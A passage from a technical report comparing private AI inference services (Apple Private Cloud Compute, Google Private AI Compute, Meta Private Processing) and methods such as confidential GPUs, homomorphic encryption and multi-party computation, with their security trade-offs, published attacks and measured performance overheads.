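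Suppose a court ordered Apple to record one suspect's requests. Apple could write a version of the software that does so, but the suspect's phone would not send requests to nodes running it unless Apple put it in the public log. Apple would also struggle to route only the suspect's requests to the altered nodes. An ordinary attested service has no such obstacle, because the company that writes the new version usually also decides which measurements to accept.

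The log doesn't prevent Apple from publishing bad software or guarantee that anyone has read a release before phones start using it. Apple allows itself up to 90 days between logging a release and publishing the image, so someone could hide a change for a few weeks, although the log would still record it.

The phone is a weak point too, since Apple writes its software and an update could loosen the check. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, the company has published the source code for the phone program that enforces the check and for the software that filters logs leaving a node.

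For most of the system, though, researchers get machine code, which takes longer to understand than source code. As of late 2025, Apple also lacked fully reproducible builds, which let anyone compile the published source and get exactly the same file. Without them, a researcher can't easily prove that the published source matches what the nodes run.

### Who has checked so far

Apple has published SOC 3 reports by an independent auditor every quarter since July 2025, and the latest covers the year to 30 April 2026. They deal with how Apple sets up nodes, keeps verifying them and protects information within them. The auditor gives no opinion on Apple's AI services, so the reports support the supply chain claims much better than the promise to delete prompts.

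Bug hunters examine the software. Amir (2026), in *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*, reports that Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, found a flaw that let an attacker write files with the highest privileges and redirect AI telemetry, the measurements a system reports about its own work. The flaw bears on Apple's promise that only approved data can leave a node.

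The discovery helps Apple's case somewhat, because an outsider found a serious flaw and got paid for reporting it. But the flaw was still there about two years after Apple announced the system, despite the small amount of software and the strict rules. Apple presumably didn't regard the flaw as a complete break, since the company paid less than its highest reward of $1 million.

### Private Cloud Compute on Google's machines

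Apple's original argument depended heavily on owning the whole system. In June 2026 it gave that up for its most demanding requests, which now run on Google Cloud using models that Apple built with technology from Google's Gemini. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* keeps the five requirements but changes the hardware to Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode, and Google's Titan chip, which checks that a server starts with the right firmware.

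Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, write that the GPUs are from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. Neither of Google's ordinary confidential GPU options combines TDX with a Blackwell card, so Apple seems to have had a better combination than other customers could choose at the time. The two, who work for Google, expect the advances to benefit all Google Cloud customers.

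Apple says it doesn't "rely solely on confidential computing technologies" to stop attacks from outside the confidential virtual machine, including side-channel attacks. Chipmakers usually advertise a short list of components to trust, known as the trusted computing base. Apple deliberately includes the firmware, the host's operating system, the guest and the application in its list, so all of them must meet its rules on publication and staff access. Apple and Google wrote an open-source host stack so that outsiders can inspect the layer that AMD and Intel tell customers to treat as hostile.

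Adding a publicly checkable service to the hardware protection makes sense if the two fail for different reasons. TDX should hold even if the hypervisor is malicious. If somebody finds a leak in TDX, an attacker still has to get malicious code onto a host that has public software and no administrator login. However, publishing the host's software does little against a technician with an interposer, because the published software would run as normal.

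Apple keeps an append-only, verifiable ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in its fleet. According to InfoQ (2026), it tracks every physical component independently instead of relying on Google's attestation. If an attacker bought a server with the same Intel processor, took it apart and extracted the key that signs its reports, ordinary attestation would accept reports signed with that key because the chip is genuine. If Apple rejects any chip missing from its ledger, as the design implies, the stolen key is useless. The ledger gives less protection if somebody tampers with a machine already on it.

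For components that could leak user data if compromised, Apple also bases attestation on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so a thief who stole Intel's signing secrets would still need another vendor's. Apple doesn't specify which vendors attest which component. If one of the two is Google, whose Titan chip is in every server, an order to Google would defeat one root of trust, and the protection would depend on the other vendor.

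The nodes' attested keys are in a separate confidential virtual machine that takes no outside input. The software that first reads incoming network data is the easiest part to attack, because anyone can send it a malformed request. Apple runs that software in its own process, away from the keys, and frequently replaces the shared inference software. An intruder who broke in through a malformed request might read some traffic for a short time, but couldn't easily steal a key and impersonate the node.

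### Whether the full protections have arrived

Apple announced the Google Cloud version before it was finished, and said in June that it would move "towards the complete set of protections throughout the summer preview period". It also promised an updated security guide and details of a research programme later in the year.

Users' data was moving to Google Cloud during that period. Christoffel reported in July that Apple had started asking permission to send data to Google Cloud, and that some iOS 26 apps already used it (*Apple adds new popup for AI features*, 2026). Apple ended the preview of the new Siri on 14 September by releasing it to the public with iOS 27 (Miller, *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data*, 2026).

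As of early December, Apple does not appear to have announced that all the promised protections are in place, though it may have finished adding them without a separate announcement. A user who accepted the prompt in July couldn't have known which ones already applied, which is awkward for a service that is supposed to let people check rather than trust. The updated guide would resolve much of this uncertainty if it listed each protection and the date it took effect.

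Users can at least see when their phones used the service. SlashGear's *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually See?* explains how to export a report of the requests an iPhone has sent to Private Cloud Compute.

### Google, Meta and others

Google announced its own version, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on TPUs, the AI chips Google designs. Google says, starting with its sixth generation of TPUs, only attested workloads run on the trusted nodes and administrators can't get into them. The nodes also attest to each other before they exchange data, which matters because a large model needs many nodes.

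The security company NCC Group reviewed selected parts of the system from spring 2025. Its public report (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as giving data sent to the cloud the same privacy as data that stays on the phone. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the review's conclusion that Google has robustly limited the risk of exposure "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". Users are thus in much the same position as customers of Amazon's Nitro. The reviewers also note that the system relies on proprietary hardware.

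Google has published a ledger for the service, but as of late 2025 it hadn't published the source code. A ledger of hashes lets outsiders see things like how often the software changes, but not what changed, so Apple's practice of publishing the software images is a much stronger commitment.

The two companies also seem to be moving apart on stored data. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory*, reports that Google wants the assistant to remember information across a user's devices. Such a service can't be stateless in Apple's sense, because it has to store personal data between requests and find the right person's data each time, which makes it harder to hide who is asking. Google may have a good way to encrypt this memory, and many users will want the feature, but an attacker who broke the system might get months of a person's data instead of one request.

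Meta's Private Processing, which lets WhatsApp users have an AI model summarise their messages, runs on AMD processors with SEV-SNP and NVIDIA GPUs. Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to examine it, and the published findings show why the hardware isn't enough. For example, Meta hid users' internet addresses behind a relay, as Apple does, but a malicious server could have identified each phone by giving it a different encryption key. Apple avoids this by publishing the keys in its log, so that everyone can see they get the same ones.

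Trail of Bits also found that Meta's attestation reports had no proof of freshness, which Meta has since fixed. An attacker who physically extracted a key from one machine could have reused the matching report indefinitely. The auditors also rated the lack of reproducible builds as a high-severity problem, because a single changed instruction could add a backdoor that reviewers couldn't find. Meta had made only partial progress on reproducible builds by late 2025.

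| Service | Hardware | What outsiders can inspect | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple PCC, own data centres | Apple chips with Secure Enclave | Software image of every production release, some source code | Quarterly SOC 3 reports on how Apple sets up and verifies nodes |
| Apple PCC on Google Cloud | Intel TDX, NVIDIA Blackwell, Google Titan | Open-source host stack; Apple promises all software images | Launched after the period that the latest SOC 3 report covers |
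| Google Private AI Compute | Google TPUs | A ledger, but no source code as of late 2025 | NCC Group, selected parts |
| Meta Private Processing | AMD SEV-SNP, NVIDIA GPUs | Builds not fully reproducible as of late 2025 | Trail of Bits |
| Microsoft Azure confidential virtual machines | Processors with TDX or SEV-SNP | Up to the customer, who supplies the software | Depends on the customer's service |
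| Anthropic's design with Pattern Labs (2025) | Any suitable TEE, with or without GPU support | Shared or open source recommended | Security reviews and test attacks recommended |
| OpenAI's plan (late 2025) | Not announced with the plan | Not announced with the plan | Not announced with the plan |

OpenAI added encryption that starts on the user's device to its long-term roadmap in late 2025, after a court ordered it to hand over 20 million user chats in a copyright lawsuit by the New York Times. It said private conversations should become inaccessible even to OpenAI, with automated checks for serious misuse.

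Unlike Apple, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud sell the parts for a private service and leave the customer to build it. Google, for example, offers code libraries that let a customer's app check an inference server's attestation before sending it an encrypted prompt. A hospital could use such parts to build something like Private Cloud Compute for its own staff, but it would also have to do the work that made Apple's version distinctive, such as removing the login tools and publishing each release.

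### The model owner's side

A developer that rents machines to run a secret model needs similar checks to protect its weights. Users would like all the software to be public, but the developer also wants to hide the model's design. Pattern Labs and Anthropic address this conflict by making the protected program a generic loader, which anyone may read because it contains no secrets. The model's weights and architecture arrive encrypted, and the loader decrypts them only inside the TEE.

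The encrypted architecture is a set of instructions that the user can't read, so the loader must ensure that those instructions can only compute an answer. If the model's files could also make the server write the prompt to disk, publishing the loader would give the user little assurance.

Pattern Labs, since renamed Irregular, and Anthropic also worry about who compiles the program. During compilation, a developer could add a few lines that record prompts, or a cloud company could add a few that copy the weights, and the source code would not show either change. Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer a reproducible build, in which every party compiles the source and compares the results. Otherwise, the parties can use analysis tools to compare the program with its source, or adopt a program that an outside group has already built and checked.

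Somebody has to store the key that decrypts the weights. The cloud company's key service is the most convenient place, but a thief who took over the developer's administrator account could edit the access policy and decrypt the model. A server that the developer runs elsewhere avoids this, but the developer must build it securely and check attestation reports correctly. Keeping the key inside the TEE that uses it is the safest option and the most awkward, because some enclaves have no permanent storage. The operator might have to keep one running all the time with the key in its memory.

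### Systemic and introduced risks

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the risks into systemic and introduced. Systemic risks come with the components, such as a flaw in the processor's isolation, a part tampered with before delivery, or a cipher that mathematicians learn to break. Introduced risks come from the people who assemble the service. They might leave debugging on, let too many accounts edit the key policy, or forget to withdraw the key from an old version with known flaws.

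Developers can do little about systemic risks except watch for announcements and install fixes quickly, but for introduced risks they can order security reviews and hire people to attack the system. By this division, the flaw that RMPocalypse exploited in AMD's processors was systemic. The flaws Trail of Bits found in Meta's service were introduced, as was the sample policy from Bartock and colleagues that would have released a model's key to any genuine TDX guest.

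Outsiders who can read a service's software have a good chance of finding introduced flaws, but they can't read the designs of most processors and GPUs. A service that publishes all its code can therefore still fail because of a fault in a chip. Apple's two roots of trust and hardware ledger reduce this risk without making the chips easier to inspect.

Some introduced risks are particular to AI because the models are so large. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes. AES-GCM, the cipher that NVIDIA uses on the link to the GPU, can encrypt at most about 64 gibibytes in one message, so a developer that used it would have to split the model into at least 30 pieces and never reuse a counter value with the same key. A thief may also copy the encrypted file and keep it until somebody steals the key or breaks the cipher. The thief would gain little from a model that will be out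 of date in a year, but a dangerous model could still be worth having.

### RAND's two highest levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels for model weights. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise them, the top two, SL4 and SL5, are for models so dangerous that their theft would be a serious risk. The attackers at these levels range from leading cyber institutions and state-sponsored groups to the most capable nation-states.

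RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for both levels where it is available, with conditions. The TEE must protect against physical attacks. The key to the weights must be generated and stored inside the TEE, which rules out the cloud company's key service. The code must be specified, audited and signed in advance, and the audit must show that it uses the weights only as the AI work requires. For SL5, RAND also recommends a team of experts to look for unknown flaws in every component, since waiting for others to announce them is too slow against such attackers.

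The condition on physical attacks is the hardest to meet with the products on sale. RAND's guide page *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists AMD's SEV, Intel's TDX and SGX, and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves among the commercial options. So far their makers have left the defence against interposers to the data centre, so a developer aiming for SL4 today would have to add guards, sealed machines and its own hardware inspections. Apple's imaging and tamper switches, built to protect people's phone requests, are a working example.

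## The case for computing on encrypted data

Even a well-guarded TEE decrypts data on a chip in the cloud provider's building, and its protection fails if an attacker opens the chip or steals its signing key. Computing on encrypted data would avoid both problems because the server would never have a decryption key. The hospital would encrypt a patient's letter on its own computer, and the cloud would run the model on the encrypted letter. As De Castro, Escudero and colleagues (2025) point out in *EncryptedLLM*, the result also stays encrypted, so only the client, here the hospital, can read it.

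When a server computes on encrypted data, the protection depends on the difficulty of a mathematical problem, usually ring learning with errors. Designers commonly choose keys so that the best known attack would take about 2^128 steps. Nobody has proved that a faster attack doesn't exist, but a technician with an interposer would capture only data that the server itself can't read.

### Adding two numbers without decrypting them

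Encryption that allows computing on encrypted data is called homomorphic. Most of the recent homomorphic systems for language models use a scheme called CKKS, named after its four inventors. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives its formulas, and a toy version with single numbers shows the idea.

Suppose a hospital wants the cloud to add 12 and 30. The hospital's secret key is 37, and all arithmetic wraps around at 1,000, so 1,001 becomes 1. The hospital multiplies its numbers by 10 to leave room for small errors, which gives 120 and 300.

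1. To encrypt 120, the hospital picks a random number, 412, and a small random error, 1. It calculates 120 + 1 − 412 × 37, which wraps round to 877. The ciphertext is the pair (412, 877).
2. To encrypt 300, it picks 685 and an error of −2. The same calculation gives the pair (685, 953).
3. The cloud adds the pairs and gets (97, 830) after wrapping round. It has seen neither the key nor the numbers.
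4. The hospital calculates 97 × 37 + 830, which wraps round to 419. Dividing by 10 gives 41.9, which it rounds to 42.

The errors make the answer slightly wrong, but without them, anyone who knew a few of the hospital's numbers could work out the key by simple algebra. A key of 37 is useless in practice. Real systems typically replace each number in the pair with a polynomial of 65,536 coefficients, and one ciphertext can hold 32,768 values that the server processes together.

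Multiplication also works, but it uses up part of the range in which the numbers wrap round. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a ciphertext allows at most 13 multiplications in a row. The server then has to refresh it, without decrypting it, in a slow operation called bootstrapping. On a GPU, bootstrapping took 1.78 of the 3.02 seconds the system spent on each layer of a model.

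In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) assume that the server follows the agreed procedure and treat the length of the prompt as public. A dishonest server could run a different model, and the client would have no attestation report to check. The server also holds the model's weights unencrypted, so a developer who rents the server would expose its weights to the cloud operator, even though its customers' prompts were safe.

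### Splitting a number into random shares

Secure multi-party computation spreads the work over several computers so that none of them sees the data. For example, a hospital can split a patient's blood glucose reading of 128 between two servers, using arithmetic that wraps around to 0 at 1,000. It gives one server a random number, 731, and the other server 397, because 731 + 397 = 1,128, which wraps around to 128. Each share on its own is a random number, so neither server can work out the reading from its share.

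If the model has to multiply the reading by 3, each server multiplies its own share by 3, and one gets 193 and the other 191. The hospital adds these and gets 384, which is 3 × 128. The servers don't need to exchange data for this step, but they do when they multiply two secret numbers, which a language model does whenever it compares one part of a prompt with another.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) puts the total size of those messages at about 285 gigabytes for an early system called Iron and 60 gigabytes for a later one, BOLT. At 400 megabytes a second, even 60 gigabytes would take two and a half minutes to send. In the setup tested in *FuseFSS* (2026), two servers with one GPU each receive special keys before the request arrives, so some of the work is done before the user starts waiting.

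The servers also must not collude. If one cloud company ran both, it could add the shares together. Even if two companies ran them, a government could order each to hand over its share. The hospital could act as one of the parties itself, but its computer would then have to take part throughout the calculation.

### Why the non-linear steps are expensive

Between its matrix multiplications, a neural network applies non-linear functions. One of the simplest, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. An ordinary processor only has to check the sign, but a server can't read the sign from a ciphertext or from a single secret share such as 731.

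Llama 3, the open model in many of these experiments, needs exponentials, division and inverse square roots. In multi-party computation, the servers exchange more messages to compute these functions. Under CKKS, the server can only add and multiply, so engineers replace each function with a polynomial approximation. An accurate approximation takes many multiplications in a row, which requires more bootstrapping.

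The computation required also depends on the range of inputs. Under a standard bound that Fan and colleagues use, doubling the range doubles the polynomial degree that guarantees enough accuracy. Language models have a wide range because a few of their internal values are far larger than the rest. Park and colleagues reduce these outliers by adding fixed tokens at the start of the prompt and spreading the largest values over many positions.

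Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *ROSETTA* that non-linear steps took more than 70% of the time needed to generate a token. Their system runs some of these steps in a second encryption scheme, TFHE, which can look up answers in a table. This cut the time to calculate 1/x on a CPU from over 40 seconds to 4.8 seconds. The approximations made the models only 1.4% worse, on average, on a standard measure of how well they predict text.

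### How fast it runs now

For comparison, *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) reports a measured speed of 240 tokens a second for an unprotected Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, on a server with one A100 GPU. That is probably the total for several simultaneous requests, so the gap for a single user may be smaller than it appears in the table. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the newest results for reading encrypted prompts. For multi-party computation, the reference point is still *PUMA* (2023), the first such system to run a model with 7 billion weights.

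| System | Model | Hardware | Reading the prompt | Each output token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection, measured by Saini and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | One A100 | — | 0.004 s |
| Park and colleagues, January 2026 | Llama-2-7B | Eight RTX 4090s | 85 s for 4,096 tokens, 128 of them encrypted | 33 s |
| Cachemir, by Yu and colleagues, February 2026 | Llama-3-8B | One A100 | — | 97 s |
| Fan and colleagues, September 2026 | Llama-3-8B | One H100 | 366 s for 128 tokens | — |
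| ROSETTA, by Yu and colleagues, November 2026 | Llama-3-8B | One A100 | — | 311–407 s |
| You and colleagues, November 2026 | Llama-3-8B | One H100 | 94.5 s for 128 tokens | — |
| You and colleagues, November 2026 | Llama-3-8B | Eight H100s | 25.3 s for 128 tokens | — |
| *PUMA*, 2023 | LLaMA-7B | Three parties | — | About 300 s |

A 200-token summary of a patient's letter would take under a second to generate without protection, an hour and 50 minutes at the speed Park and colleagues report, and more than 17 hours with ROSETTA.

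The figure of 97 seconds per token for Cachemir looks too low. ROSETTA reports 490 to 586 seconds per token for the same system on the same type of GPU. Three people worked on both papers, so the slower result probably deserves more weight.

Computing on encrypted data also requires much more memory. Cachemir's encrypted KV cache takes up about 17 gigabytes for 1,024 tokens, roughly 130 times as much as an ordinary one for the same model. The weights, once encoded for encrypted computation, fill hundreds of gigabytes.

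Multi-party computation is not an easy solution. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), most researchers have tested cryptographic methods only on models about the size of BERT, a 2018 language model much smaller than today's large models.

### Sending masked work to an ordinary GPU

Some researchers still use a TEE but do only a small part of the work inside it. The TEE adds random noise to its data and sends the result to an unprotected GPU, which does the heavy multiplication. If the secret value is 5 and the weight is 3, the TEE might add 40 and send 45. The GPU returns 135. The TEE subtracts the noise's contribution, 120 (40 × 3), and gets 15. It then does the non-linear steps itself on the unmasked data.

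This approach gives up much of the appeal of cryptography, because an attacker who broke into the TEE would find both the data and the noise. But it suits machines whose GPUs have no confidential mode, such as a company's own servers or a phone. Many of these designs protect the developer's weights from the owner of the machine. One of them, TransLinkGuard, shuffles the weights into a secret order before delivery. Only the TEE stores that order, and the noise is meant to hide it.

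To subtract the effect of fresh noise, the TEE has to multiply the noise by the weights, which is the work it was meant to avoid. When Saini and colleagues timed this on Llama-3-8B, a user waited 187 seconds for the first token with fresh noise, against 3.6 seconds when the TEE used noise whose effects it had calculated beforehand.

### The attack on reused noise

The faster method prepares a small set of noise patterns at startup, ten in the main experiments, and stores their effects. For each request, the TEE mixes these patterns in new random proportions, so the masks look different but are all combinations of the same ten patterns.

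A smaller case shows why that breaks the secrecy. Suppose the data is a pair of numbers, (5, 3), and every mask is a multiple of (1, 2). If the mask is 40 × (1, 2), the GPU receives (45, 83). If it is 200 × (1, 2), the GPU receives (205, 403). An attacker who doubles the first number and subtracts the second gets 7 both times, because the mask cancels and leaves 2 × 5 − 3, which depends only on the secret data.

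Saini and colleagues did the same with ten patterns spread over 14,336 numbers. They assumed the attacker controls everything outside the TEE and can choose its inputs. The attacker first sends zeros, so only noise comes back. After a little over ten tries, the attacker can build a filter that removes every future mask. The attacker then sends a 1 in each of the 14,336 positions in turn. With the noise filtered out, each reply shows where the shuffle moved that position, and the full secret order lets the attacker unlock the weights.

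| Model | Time to recover one layer's secret order |
|---|---|
| Llama-3, 8 billion weights | 6.2 minutes |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 14.3 minutes |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | 25.4 minutes |
| Llama-3.1, 405 billion | 100.7 minutes |

At that rate, the 32 layers of the smallest model would take a little over three hours. The stolen copy got the same score as the original on a mathematics test and ran at 240 tokens a second, compared with 18 for the protected version.

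Using more patterns made the attack take proportionally longer but didn't stop it, and neither did mixing a random selection of them. A second attack defeated a related safeguard, in which the TEE hides test questions among the real work to detect tampering by the GPU. Those questions also came from ten fixed patterns, so the attacker could recognise them, answer them correctly and tamper with everything else. The team ran both attacks on its own simulations of the published designs, but the flaw is mathematical and doesn't depend on a programming mistake.

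Newer designs still reuse part of their noise. In *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a confidential virtual machine and an ordinary GPU to hide prompts and answers from the cloud. They draw fresh random numbers for each token but build all the masks from one fixed base, which the cloud knows. Existing attacks recovered an average of 1.34% of the tokens, compared with over 97.5% without masks.

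That result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the base has fewer dimensions than the data it hides. The cloud should therefore be able to find combinations in which the masks cancel, as in the example with (1, 2). A larger base would leak less of the prompt but reveal more about the weights to the client's side.

### What speed would be enough

Supporters of hardware isolation reply that cryptographic methods are still far too slow. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) calls TEEs "the only pragmatic solution" for language models, and *Trusted Model Environment* puts the slowdown from TEEs at under 7%. The supporters are right about chatbots that run large models.

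People read at very roughly five tokens a second, so a chat service needs to produce a token about every 0.2 seconds. Park and colleagues report 33 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights on eight GPUs, which is about 165 times too slow. A model with 700 billion weights would need a further 100-fold speedup, even if the time per token grew only in proportion to the model's size.

Work that can wait doesn't need to run as fast. At two seconds a token, a hospital could have its 200-token summary in about seven minutes, which would be fine for letters it processes overnight. That rate would require a speedup of about 16 times. Recent progress makes this plausible for small models. Reading 128 encrypted tokens on eight H100s took 295 seconds in a 2025 system and takes 25 now. Buying more GPUs won't be enough, though, because You and colleagues found that eight GPUs ran less than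 four times as fast as one.

The methods may already be fast enough for a short question with a one-word answer. The model only has to process the prompt, which takes 85 seconds for 128 tokens on a single RTX PRO 6000. If that card rents for $2 an hour, the answer costs about five cents. In about a minute and a half, a hospital could check whether a patient's short message is urgent, if a model with 8 billion weights is accurate enough.

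## Does protection cost too much for AI workloads?

Computing on encrypted data makes a language model thousands of times slower. Hardware isolation slows it far less. Some published tests found that a server lost under 1% of its throughput (the tokens it produces per second for all its users together), while others found losses of almost 40%. Most of that difference comes from the server's software and the kind of work it does, so customers have some control over the slowdown.

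### One server with the protection on and off

Asad and Grunseid made the most careful comparison on recent hardware, using a server with eight B200 GPUs. They ran each workload twice on the same GPUs and disks, changing only whether the GPUs were in confidential mode and the virtual machine ran under TDX. Their company, Confidential.ai, sells confidential inference and benefits from low overhead figures, but they also published unfavorable results.

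The main inference test used MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 6 billion of its 229 billion weights for each token. With 32 requests at a time, 1,024-token prompts and 2,048-token answers, protection reduced throughput by about 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. A tuned server with one GPU lost under 1%. The standard version of SGLang, an open-source model server similar to vLLM, lost 34 to 39% when it ran a small model on one GPU. Training on all eight GPUs took 10 to 13% longer with protection in the recommended configurations.

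Protection barely slows the GPU's own arithmetic. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) timed matrix multiplication on a B300, a newer Blackwell GPU, and found that it ran at 99.8% of normal speed with protection on. (Both work for Phala, which sells confidential computing.) Nearly all the slowdown comes from moving commands or data between chips.

### The cost of giving the GPU work

A CPU sends work to a GPU in small pieces, and each transfer is called a submission. In confidential mode, submissions pass through an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid found that this raised the time for one submission from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds.

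The researchers then wrote a small program that imitates a language model producing one token for each of eight users. It runs five multiplications in each of 36 layers and one more at the end, for a total of 181 submissions. At 12 microseconds per submission, the protection should add about 2.2 milliseconds. The measured time per step rose by 3.7 milliseconds, from 2.644 to 6.358, so their estimate leaves 1.5 milliseconds, or about 40% of the rise, unexplained.

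The paper never reconciles the two numbers. It comes closest when it calls 12 microseconds "a floor" and reports about 31 microseconds per submission on a guest with eight GPUs. The measured rise works out to 20.5 microseconds per submission, which is between those figures, but this test used one GPU. Copying the finished tokens back to the CPU can't explain much either, since another test in the paper put that at about 5 microseconds. Perhaps a real multiplication takes longer to submit than the command used to get the 12-microsecond figure, but the paper doesn't test this.

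The estimate worked better on a real server. When vLLM ran a model with 9 billion weights for eight users, each step went from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. The extra 2.28 milliseconds equals about 185 submissions at 12 microseconds each, roughly the number vLLM makes. So 12 microseconds per submission is a useful rule of thumb, but it can be well below the true overhead.

Larger batches reduce the relative overhead because the CPU makes about the same number of submissions for 64 users as for eight. An extra 2.28 milliseconds lengthens a 4.5-millisecond step by about 50%, but a 15-millisecond step by only about 15%. Asad and Grunseid expect a penalty of about 15% for this server at the batch sizes that commercial services use, although they calculated that figure and didn't measure it.

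The other remedy is to record the commands in advance. NVIDIA's software can store a sequence of commands as a "CUDA graph", which the CPU then starts with a single submission. With the entire step recorded, the imitation model took 2,589 microseconds in confidential mode and 2,500 without it, so the penalty fell from 140% to 4%. vLLM doesn't get the full benefit because it breaks the recording at every attention layer.

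### Waiting for tokens to come back

SGLang normally prepares the next step while the latest tokens are still being copied to the CPU. In confidential mode, it has to wait for each copy to finish, and the GPU sits idle. In the test with the 39% loss, the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%.

Asad and Grunseid moved the waiting to a separate thread so that the main program could carry on. With this and other fixes, the loss on one GPU fell below 1% at every load they tried with short prompts, though it was still 6.5% in one test with longer prompts. They used a model with 72 billion weights, whereas the 39% loss was for a model with 8 billion. Fixed overhead takes up a smaller share of a bigger model's running time, so the comparison probably overstates the improvement somewhat.

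Yin and Wang traced a similar loss in vLLM to a different cause. On a B300, a model with 27 billion weights lost 26% of its throughput, and almost all of the added time came from 1,138 small copies from the CPU to the GPU. Each took 1,389 microseconds instead of 32. They ruled out submission overhead, which Asad and Grunseid blame for vLLM's losses. The two teams used different models, GPUs and loads, so both may be right about their own tests. Engineers with a slow server should check for both problems.

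Yin and Wang's simplest fix is to turn off the setting that overlaps the steps. On the B300, this raised confidential throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens a second. They report a remaining penalty of about 1% compared with an unprotected server that also has the setting off. But an unprotected server with the setting on reached 4,522 tokens a second, so protection still reduces the customer's throughput by 9%.

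### The cost of encrypting traffic between GPUs

NVLink encryption also slows models that span several GPUs. Larger batches don't remove this slowdown, because every byte must be encrypted. Asad and Grunseid found that the speed of a common operation in which GPUs combine their results fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes a second. Their table lists this as a 10% loss, but the drop between those two speeds is 16%. Very short messages between GPUs took about four times as long.

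The slowdown a user notices depends on how long the GPUs spend exchanging data. They exchange large amounts to read a prompt and small amounts to generate each token. On eight GPUs, protection reduced MiniMax-M2.7's throughput by 14.4% for 256-token answers and 1.1% for 2,048-token answers. The loss for a 200-token summary of a patient's letter would be near the higher figure.

Dividing the model among fewer GPUs reduces the penalty. With four GPUs, the penalty was half that with eight, and throughput was still 94% as high, because this model gains little from the extra four. A customer who has to rent all eight could run two copies of the model on four GPUs each.

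Training doesn't produce long answers that would offset the time spent on this traffic. Asad and Grunseid trained a 41-billion-weight model, which took 15.8 seconds per step with protection and 13.95 without it. A mixture-of-experts model of similar size took 2.40 seconds with protection and 2.16 without it. Their headline range leaves out a third test, in which the 41-billion-weight model trained with 8-bit numbers and took 24% longer with protection. They recommend 16-bit numbers for confidential training.

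*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an older study, found much larger slowdowns, with training on four GPUs taking 8.7 times as long on average. NVIDIA had not yet released drivers for this kind of training, so the researchers imitated the encryption with their own programs running on the GPUs. Blackwell encrypts in dedicated hardware, so its measured slowdown is a better guide. The study's advice to send fewer, larger messages still makes sense, as doing so cut the slowdown for one model from about 42 times to three times.

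### Loading weights and moving caches

Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes a second between the CPU and a confidential GPU. Loading a 70-gigabyte model, with 70 billion weights at one byte each, would therefore take about seven seconds. It would take 1.3 seconds at the 55 gigabytes a second that Yin and Wang measured without protection. The extra six seconds hardly matter for a service that loads its model once and runs for weeks.

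Loading a model can be far slower in practice. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 63-gigabyte model with vLLM's standard loader, because it sent everything through one encrypted connection and prepared the data piece by piece. Their own loader, which opens several connections in advance, took 8.4 seconds.

The slow link matters more when a server keeps moving data while it runs. On the B300, copying a KV cache back from CPU memory raised the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Turning off the overlap setting cut the wait to 413 milliseconds, and keeping the cache on the GPU would avoid the copying.

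### Why other tests got different numbers

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) used to be the usual reference point for the slowdown. In its tests, a model with 8 billion weights lost 7% of its speed on an H100 and 9% on an H200, and one with 70 billion lost almost nothing. But the larger model produced only about 2.5 tokens a second on the H100, and a fixed delay is negligible in a step that takes 0.4 seconds. The near-zero result is therefore weak evidence of how much a fast server would slow down.

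Researchers at ETH Zurich got similar results a year later. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports a performance loss of 4 to 8% for a model with 7 billion weights on an H100, and the loss shrank as batches and prompts grew. They also ran the model on Intel CPUs without a GPU, where the loss was about 5 to 6% with SGX and 5.5 to 11% with TDX. Part of the TDX loss came from running in a virtual machine, which by itself caused a loss of 2 to 5%.

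Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found a bigger slowdown on a rented Google machine. Throughput fell by 15% and 17.5% for the two models, measured against normal speed. The paper reports these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the confidential speed. The wait for the first token grew by 22% and 28%. With Qwen3-30B, the confidential server's throughput stopped rising at 32 simultaneous requests, compared with about 40 for the ordinary server.

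Qwen3-30B lost more performance than the smaller Mistral-7B, although Zhu and colleagues had found that larger models lose less. This is probably because Qwen3-30B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion weights per token, so each step is short and fixed overhead takes up more of it. Yin and Wang saw the same pattern on the B300, where mixture-of-experts models lost 25 to 28% and ordinary ones 13 to 14%. Time per step is a better guide to the loss than the total number of weights.

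Faster GPUs lose more performance for the same reason. In Yin and Wang's tests, an RTX PRO 6000 lost about 10% and the much faster B300 lost 26% when running the same software and workload.

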